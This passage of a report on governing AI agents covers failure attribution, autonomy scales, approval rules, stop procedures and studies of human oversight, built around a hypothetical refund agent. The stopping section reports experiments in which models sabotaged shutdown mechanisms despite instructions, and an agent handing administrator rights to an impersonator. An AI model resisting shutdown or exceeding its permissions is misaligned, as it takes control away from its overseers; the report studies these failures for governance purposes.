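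| Authorisation | It can narrow or withdraw any agent's permissions | It controls its own agent's permissions but cannot reverse a deal by itself | It controls its own agent's permissions, and nobody can shut down the others |
| Oversight | It can inspect and stop any agent | It can stop its own agent but needs shared monitoring to see wider patterns | It can stop its own agent, but nobody is placed to monitor the whole |
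| Evaluation | It can test the complete system | It needs joint tests, or must simulate its partners' agents | It can test only against guesses about unknown agents |

In the headphones case, the retailer governs both agents, so it can open the instruction file, correct it and test the agents together. If a separate company governed the fraud agent and served several retailers under common rules, the retailer would lose direct access to the file and to half of the log. The rules would have to provide for shared identities and tamper-evident records. Each company could cryptographically sign its part of the record, which would show that it vouched for the record but not that the events happened.

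Mistakes also become harder to undo. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer realises during a negotiation that it set its purchasing agent's limit too high, and lowers it from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel such an order, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

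A company can end up in a less governed setting without deciding to. The retailer built its refund agent to answer people, but a customer may have a personal AI agent write the emails. If that customer has accepted the retailer's terms and can be relied on to keep them, Reid and colleagues would treat this as a shared-rules case. If the customer is unknown, the case belongs in the setting with no common authority, where they advise treating every counterparty as untrusted. The retailer still has its $100 limit and can switch off its own agent, but it cannot inspect the customer's agent or make anyone correct it.

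Most companies do not yet face this at scale. The industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding, where one agent often hands subtasks to others. Much of the evidence about failures between agents therefore comes from experiments.

### Can software find the agent at fault?

Even when one organisation holds all the logs, someone has to read them to find which agent caused a failure and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents, on practical questions that mostly require research. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand.

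Zhang and colleagues count an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest. Under this rule, the fraud agent would be responsible for the headphones refund, even though acting on the employee's note would also have prevented it. Blaming each failure on a single error requires some rule of this kind, but an early mistake is not always worse than a later failure to catch it.

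Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly halving it and choosing which half contained the mistake.

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing, averaged the same way. In the longest Magentic-One logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not reliably do better.

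These methods are far too unreliable to determine whether a particular person or supplier was at fault, but they might still help an investigator. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which could give an investigator a place to start reading. All three methods also identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors across those runs. A retailer with hundreds of bad refunds could use such totals to decide which agent to repair first.

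GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. But later work also shows a gap between naming the agent and finding the step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole Magentic-One logs, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. An investigator who checked only the agent's name would often accept a wrong explanation. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) still found that models performed poorly when simply asked for the failing step, and investigated whether they encode the answer without expressing it.

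Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that the tests are largely to blame for models' poor scores at finding faulty steps. They had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 logs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for instance, while another would accept it starting with code. When Kim and colleagues sampled models' answers several times and compared them with this range of opinions, the models matched the experts closely. Having several plausible leads is useful for debugging, but it makes disputes harder to settle, since two competent investigators could read the same log and blame different agents.

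Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. The dataset Who&When Pro starts with successful runs, inserts one error into each, and keeps those that then fail, which gives 12,326 cases (*ReCast*, 2026). The labels don't depend on an expert's opinion, but planted errors can be unrealistic. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help predict the labels. On another dataset, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. It did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so high scores on planted errors may not carry over to real failures.

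These tests also omit some of what the retailer would have to do. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed, whereas the headphones refund looked like any other until someone questioned it. Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A tool that always names an agent would get all 12 wrong. In the headphones case, it would probably name the fraud agent and miss the person who forgot to update the file.

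The retailer could get better evidence by rerunning the claim in a test environment with only the file changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this kind of experiment in its title. Agents do not always behave the same way, so one rerun would not be enough. But if the agents wrongly paid in 19 of 20 runs with the old file and in only one of 20 with the new one, the file was almost certainly a cause. The retailer would still have to ask who should have updated the file.

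### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Better investigations would not help if responsibility for some outcomes cannot be divided among the participants. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that this can happen in feedback loops containing both people and AI agents. For example, the refund agent drafts a reply, an employee corrects it, and the agent adapts its next draft to the correction.

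The theorem uses a measure called compound autonomy, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. An agent that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.75 on the second has a compound autonomy of 0.6. The theorem uses Λ, the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops.

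Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing up responsibility:

- Anyone who bears a share must have causally affected the outcome.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one participant must bear more than some minimum share.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The argument is short. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the agents do is hidden from everyone else. A loop with n participants can therefore carry at most n × (1 − Λ) of the responsibility. If this is less than 1, some responsibility is left over that nobody may bear. This happens whenever Λ is above the threshold, which they call the Accountability Horizon:

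Λ* = 1 − 1/|C_min|

Here C_min is the smallest loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of people and agents in it. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.8 for a loop of five. If the refund agent has a compound autonomy of 0.6 and forms a loop with one employee, the two can bear at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the responsibility, so 20% is unassigned. In a loop of five with the same compound autonomy, the limit would be 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is more than enough to cover all of it. Adding people to a loop therefore makes responsibility easier to assign in this model, although in real organisations people can usually shift blame more easily when more of them are involved.

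The theorem also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what it does on its own private information. It further assumes that feedback around the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that participants can foresee an outcome only if they affect it. The theorem does not apply to systems without a mixed loop, however autonomous their agents are. It would not apply to the headphones refund, because the work passed in one direction from the fraud agent to the refund agent and then to the payment system.

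Tibebu and Shemtaga apply their model to a hypothetical trading system with a threshold of about 0.667. The system's compound autonomy is 0.621, just below the threshold, but with more autonomous agents it rises to 0.7 and 10% of the responsibility is left unassigned. They also ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which behaved as predicted. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet estimated these autonomy scores for a real company's agents.

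The step about foresight looks doubtful because it moves from how much a participant's information reveals about an outcome to how likely the participant should think that outcome is, and these can differ. Suppose a loop wrongly pays 90% of suspicious claims. An employee who knows this record can predict a wrong payment with 90% probability, even without insight into the agent's reasoning. With a compound autonomy of 0.6, the theorem would cap that foresight at 40%. The theorem therefore seems to need either a further assumption that the outcome is rare or a different definition of foresight.

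### Whether responsibility has to follow causation

Even if the proof can be repaired, its axioms do not fit the law very well. Employers, for example, can be liable for harm they neither caused nor foresaw. Where foreseeability does matter, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, and they do not limit a defendant's share to the probability of the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves see joint liability as a precedent for the collective accountability they favour above the threshold.

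The model also includes only people and AI agents, so it leaves out the retailer as a company. It assigns people outside the loop no share of responsibility for the loop's joint outcomes. The head of customer service may have decided to launch the agent and let it adapt to corrections, but would bear none of that responsibility unless they also took part in the loop. Most organisations would want whoever made that decision to be among those held most responsible.

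Reid and colleagues do not discuss the theorem, but they write that accountability can attach to roles an organisation assigns in advance, such as system owners, approvers and control owners, so it does not depend on an investigator finding one decisive actor. Tibebu and Shemtaga's own framework allows for this. They show that an organisation can keep highly autonomous agents and still assign all the responsibility if it names a human overseer, but this breaks the rules on causation and foresight when that person had no effect on the outcome.

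For most organisations this drawback seems acceptable, because accepting a role differs from being blamed for an act. The head of customer service can agree beforehand to explain the agent's failures, correct them and answer for its setup, without claiming to have caused each bad refund. The theorem is a stronger objection to disciplining an employee in the loop for an outcome they could neither predict nor prevent.

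Roles can also leave gaps between agents. Reid and colleagues want someone to answer for the business process an agent carries out, as well as for the agent's actions and the guardrails that constrain it. At the retailer, one person would be in charge of refunds from claim to payment, including what the fraud agent passes to the refund agent. That person could answer for the $80 while engineers are still comparing logs. The engineers would still have to find the outdated file, because until then the fraud agent will keep rating customers with six claims as low risk.

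## Levels of autonomy and points of human approval

Whoever is accountable for the refund process also has to decide how much the agent may do before a person gets involved. The $100 limit is one such decision. Researchers have proposed scales for grading an agent's autonomy and rules for choosing approval points, where an agent must wait for a person's consent.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels depend on the role left to the user. The refund agent could work at any of these levels.

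| Level | User's role | What the refund agent would do | What the employee could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Look up an order or suggest an amount when asked | Decide every step and issue the refund |
| 2 | Collaborator | Check the order while the employee phones the courier | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Run the whole claim, but ask whether a photo shows damage | Give advice, request changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over |
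| 4 | Approver | Settle the claim, stopping only for a missing password or a refund above $100 | Approve or reject what the agent asks about |
| 5 | Observer | Settle every claim, whatever the amount | Read the log and switch the agent off |

The retailer's agent is closest to level 4 overall, but its autonomy varies by type of action. For a $45 refund, the employee is only an observer. For replies to customers, the agent writes a draft and a person sends it, which is closer to level 1. It therefore seems better to grade each type of action separately. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) takes roughly this approach in a system for running scientific computations. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but need approval to submit a computing job. The scale goes up to "autopilot", where an agent acts without confirmation, but the developers have not moved any type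 of action to that level.

Feng and colleagues' definition of a user includes other AI systems, so a level 4 label does not guarantee that a person approves anything. A company buying an agent should therefore ask who the approver is. The same level number can also mean different things in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI acts as the consultant at level 2, whereas at Feng and colleagues' level 3 the user is the consultant.

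### Autonomy is only part of the risk

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts a scale for self-driving cars to grade AI agents from no autonomy (A.0) to full autonomy (A.5). It also grades three other properties. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how far the agent must break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

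They give the same autonomy grade, A.3, to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. But AlphaGo gets only 1 out of 5 for efficacy because it can affect only the game, while Claude gets 3. Autonomy by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do.

The refund agent would probably also be an A.3, since it works mostly independently but relies on people for critical decisions. Its efficacy is harder to grade because a direct payment to a customer doesn't fit neatly into any of the environments Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish. These are simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones in which a person must turn the agent's output into a real effect. They present the grades as rough heuristics and suggest that considering speed and reversibility might improve them. For the retailer, Feng and colleagues' scale is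 more useful for dividing up the work, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's for deciding how strong the controls should be.

### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision because it can change independently of capability. The retailer could make its agent more autonomous by raising the limit from $100 to $1,000 without changing the model, or make it more capable by installing a better model without changing the limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise assesses what an agent can do separately from what it may do, and lets capability inform permission but not determine it.

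*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy differently, as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without help. This is worth measuring, but it does not determine how much help a company should require.

An agent's capability still limits which levels of autonomy are sensible. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then giving advice, adding more involvement until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs. They do not report running the test.

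An agent can ask for help when it needs it only if it can recognise that need. *Agents of Chaos* describes test agents that sent emails and ran commands on their own but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. This is another reason to keep the $100 check in the refund tool's code.

### The Three-Pillar framework

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, by Edward Cheng, Jeshua Cheng and Alice Siu, describes four stages of increasing autonomy. An assisted agent makes recommendations and a person decides. A collaborative agent plans and carries out work jointly with people. Under supervised autonomy, the agent performs limited tasks by itself, with human review and a way to pass difficult cases to a person. Under governed autonomy, it acts more independently but stays within policies that the organisation can enforce and audit. The refund agent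 is at the supervised stage.

An agent gains autonomy by demonstrating reliability, alignment with what people want, and safe operation. Monitoring, audit records and the ability to intervene remain in place at every stage. The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough, so a company has to decide for itself. Suppose employees check 300 refunds and find no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the rate is probably lower. This holds only if the mistakes are independent and the agent and the kind of claims it handles stay the same. A good record on $40 refunds is also weak evidence that the agent will handle $400 refunds correctly.

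The framework's approval rules specify who must approve what, when, and through which channel. In its example, an email agent writes a message, and the person who started the task must approve it through a web portal. A language model uses the activity log to check whether the condition "after email is generated" has been met. This seems an unnecessary risk when ordinary code could do the same check. The framework does allow fixed rules, including "hard" ones that block a payment above a threshold or send it to a person. "Soft" rules only raise a warning for further assessment.

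The email agent only illustrates the framework. Cheng, Cheng and Siu acknowledge that they have not validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

### Choosing approval points

Designers mostly look at whether an action is reversible, how much harm it could do, how confident the agent is, and how unusual the case is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines three of these in a simple rule. An agent should pass an action to a person if:

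p_success < τ_conf, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B_auto

Here p_success is the estimated probability of success, τ_conf is the lowest acceptable probability, and B_auto is the amount the agent may spend by itself. Suppose the retailer sets τ_conf at 0.9 and B_auto at $100. If p_success is 0.97, the $45 refund for the cracked kettle passes both tests. But the retailer cannot easily take money back from a customer, so the refund counts as irreversible and goes to an employee. Every other refund would go to an employee for the same reason, so the agent would save little work.

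With its existing limit, the retailer avoids this by accepting small irreversible losses. It could also make refunds easier to undo, for instance by holding each payment for a day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion because an error that can be undone leaves only the expense of correcting it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A mistaken refund is just as hard to recover when a manager has approved it.

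Estimates of harm should include the total across many actions, as the blender refunds show. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether an adversary can influence what the agent reads. Customers write the refund claims, and a fraudster who discovers the limit will ask for $99.

Confidence is a weaker guide, since an agent can misread a delivery record and be sure it read it correctly. Low confidence is more useful as an extra reason to ask for approval than high confidence is as a reason to proceed without it. Novelty is easier to check with code, which can flag a type of product the agent has never handled, or any claim in the week after a policy change. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, adds a trigger for when the agent has entered a loop or used up its allowed steps.

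An agent may also stop because it lacks a fact. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, distinguishes this from lacking permission. For example, an agent would ask the customer which of two orders they mean, but ask an employee whether it may refund $300.

Every additional approval point uses up users' attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. It proposes blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending only the rest to a person.

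### An approval rule for the refund agent

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose handling approvals in a separate service that all of a company's agents share. Each agent sends its request there and waits for a decision, so the company can change a rule once for every agent. They describe how an agent checks for an answer, but not what it should do if none arrives. A complete rule for the retailer, with invented figures, might look like this:

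| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When must the agent ask? | Before any refund above $100, or one that would take the day's unapproved total above $2,000. Also if the fraud agent rates the customer "high", an employee has left a note on the order, or the returns policy changed in the past week |
| Who decides? | A trained employee for refunds up to $500, and the head of customer service for larger ones or when the daily total is the reason |
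| What does the approver see? | The customer's email, the order, the delivery record, earlier refunds, and the reason for the request |
| What can the approver do? | Approve, reject, or ask a question. An approval covers one order, one amount and one payment method, and lapses after 24 hours |
| Where does the request appear? | In the support queue, with a phone alert if it is still open after two working hours |
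| What if nobody answers? | After four working hours the request also goes to the approver's deputy. After one working day the agent drops the claim, a person takes it over, and the customer gets a standard message about the delay. The agent never pays without an answer |

The refund tool has to enforce this rule, and the agent must not be able to edit it. *PegasusAI Studio* explains that its agents always ask before writing to certain files because changing those files could alter the agents' own permissions.

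Treating silence as a refusal works for refunds because most customers can wait a day. It would work much less well for an agent that responds to cyberattacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rules out approval of each action when there is less time than a competent person needs to review it. The company then has to let the system act first or not automate the task.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

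A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong, or review its work afterwards. On the weekend of the blender refunds, requiring approval for each refund above $100 would have prevented none of the losses. An alarm after 30 refunds for missing goods, with someone on duty to respond at once, would have limited the losses to about $2,700. A review on Monday morning would have found the problem only after the whole $27,000 was gone, but it could still have prevented a repeat.

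Approval therefore makes most sense for rare and serious actions, and monitoring makes most sense for frequent small ones whose damage adds up. Reviewing a sample afterwards can reveal mistakes that triggered no alarm, such as refunds the agent wrongly refused. The retailer could use all three, if its employees have time to do them properly.

### Stopping an agent

Monitoring an agent is of little use unless somebody can stop it. Instructing the model to shut down on request works only if the model obeys. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, so the figure does not show how often deployed agents would resist, but it is a good reason to stop agents through ordinary software, for example by cancelling the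 credential that gives an agent access to a payment system.

Agents can also obey too readily. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it. An idle refund agent does little harm, so the retailer could let any customer-service employee stop it but let only the head of customer service restart it.

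Perez identifies six places to halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and none of them is enough alone. If the model stops producing text, the software may still carry out requests it has already received. If the agent loses one tool, it may try another. If someone shuts down the agent's server, the agent can start again elsewhere. Halting an agent at any of these places also does not undo emails or payments it has already sent.

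Suppose the retailer stops its agent while one refund is waiting in a queue and the payment system is processing another. A third customer has already received a refund, but the order record does not show it yet. The stop procedure should cancel the refund in the queue, check whether the one in progress went through, and correct the third customer's order record. Otherwise the agent may pay some of these customers twice when it restarts. Giving each refund a unique number would let the payment system reject duplicates.

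*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback in which the system returns to a saved earlier state and takes compensating actions, where they exist, for steps it has completed. For example, it can reverse a change to an order record, but after a mistaken email it can only send a correction.

The stop procedure must also cover any agents that the first one has started. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent has started or delegated to others, and for a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake. The retailer's software could list each new agent under the one that created it, and give it a credential that stops working when its parent's does. This would not stop an agent at another company, which the retailer could only notify.

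Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Harms that someone quietly prevented are less likely to appear in such a database, so the true share may well be lower. In cases where people could have had a way to stop an agentic system but didn't have one, they usually lacked the technical means. Only two of the incidents involved a system resisting a stop. But agentic systems made up about a tenth of the cases, and most of those involved physical harm, so the findings provide little evidence about agents that do office work.

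### Whether to allow full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set in advance. At lower levels, people still decide which functions exist, so a developer can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that nobody foresaw, including ones that override human control.

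They reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. They are most concerned about safety, since failures can kill people, and about misplaced trust, which makes other failures worse. They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and that agents under some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

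The argument is plausible but rests on judgement. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how quickly risk rises with autonomy, or compare agents with and without human control on the same task. The false alarm supports a human check before irreversible actions more clearly than it supports a ban on development. Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy also leaves out some worrying systems. A refund agent that could pay any amount without human involvement would be at Feng and colleagues' level 5, but it would not meet this definition because it writes no code.

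Mitchell and colleagues discuss arguments for full autonomy. Some people think fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence, which might help with problems such as hunger, to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even then. Feng and colleagues would consider exceptions for an agent in a closed environment, or where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would require that the agent's effects be wholly contained and its capabilities both aligned and limited.

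Staged autonomy lets companies proceed without settling this debate. The retailer can learn from $50 mistakes before it risks $500 ones, and can stop at any stage. Even governed autonomy, the last stage of the Three-Pillar framework, keeps the agent within enforceable policies, so it is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' position.

Raising an agent's autonomy in steps is dangerous because each step looks small and a good record always seems to justify the next one. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a company can safely automate them. But employees may equally have stopped reading the requests. Before raising the limit, the retailer should have someone other than the original approver recheck a sample of approved refunds.

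The retailer also needs a rule for lowering the agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or environment changed. The retailer could do something similar itself by again requiring approval for every refund after a change of model, until the agent had built up a new record.

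## How well human oversight of agents works

Approval points, alarms and stop buttons all depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. In 2026 several research groups tested how well people notice problems when supervising agents, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. They need the self-control to decide on an action and follow through. They also need fitting intentions, because someone who does not care about a risk will not reduce it.

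Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions by reasoning about risk, not by experiment, and they deliberately leave open how much of each a given job requires. On their account, the first three also make a person morally responsible, so a reviewer who lacks any of them can neither prevent the harm nor fairly be blamed for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that people feel this themselves. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

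Agents undermine some of these conditions more than others. The employee who approves refunds above $100 has causal power over those refunds because they can reject any request, but they have none over a $45 refund that the agent has already paid. Epistemic access is the bigger problem. A request may look fine even though, several steps earlier, the agent misread a delivery record or used a fraud rating from an outdated file. Self-control includes staying attentive, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. Checking a long run of correct refunds is probably such a job. Agents have the least effect on intentions, which depend more on the employer. For example, a target for claims closed per hour gives an employee a good reason to approve requests quickly.

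Human oversight may also weaken over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand their work to an agent gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. In 1983, Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The 2026 work is a position paper, and most of its evidence about lost skills comes from automation and AI other than agents.

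### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because people at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight in their interviews with developers. In a priori control, developers set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, before giving it a task. In co-planning, they work out a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. In real-time monitoring, they watch the agent and step in if it goes off course. In post hoc review, they check the finished code. The developers talked most about post hoc review.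 They rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

Several developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked, whatever settings were available. When planning, they could not tell how much detail the agent needed. An agent that went wrong midway was hard to redirect, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Reviewing the code was slow because the developers had not written it themselves, and after each fix they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else.

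They coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and skimmed its output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew little about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Another shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct, which works only if the tests cover everything that might go wrong. At the retailer, a test might check that each refund goes to the original payment method and stays within $100, and all 300 mistaken blender refunds would have passed it.

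Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. With 17 interviews, they could not measure how common the shortcuts are or how many errors get through. Most of the developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, so other users may well have a harder time.

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and an agent to do them with. Sometimes the agent produced correct code, sometimes it introduced a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it introduced a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the defects that the checks exposed, but they often missed the others and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

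### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Companies that sell agents can see what people do on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. For people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

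Anthropic thinks experienced users are switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. Interruptions also don't always indicate good oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

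Anthropic also analysed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents, nearly half of them in software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude classified the actions, often without information about the customer's whole system.

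Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they may think harder about a plan than about a single command, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

People's own accounts are only slightly more reassuring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about agents' permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

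*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Such reports leave out cases where a careful user prevented the damage.

### Experiments on reviewers

Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. They studied it long before language models existed, mostly in people who worked with alarms and decision aids. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey described "learned carelessness", which develops when someone relies on a system for a long time and nothing bad happens.

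Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) used this older research to criticise 41 policies. The policies relied on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people often could not, even after training. Green worried that oversight requirements would create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems. He argued that agencies should instead have to show, before adopting a system, that their reviewers can oversee it effectively. Sterz and colleagues consider the older evidence more mixed, since human operators have caught automated errors in some studies.

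Experiments with agents mostly support Green. In one by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check.

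Better information seems to help people oversee agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it has built from the raw invoices. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, which saw different versions of the requests.

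| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

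Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequences reduced unsafe approvals by about another eight percentage points, but the groups were so small that the real effect could be zero. Even the best group approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be on a normal working day.

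A clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new way to present an agent's work and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

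### How many reviewers a company needs

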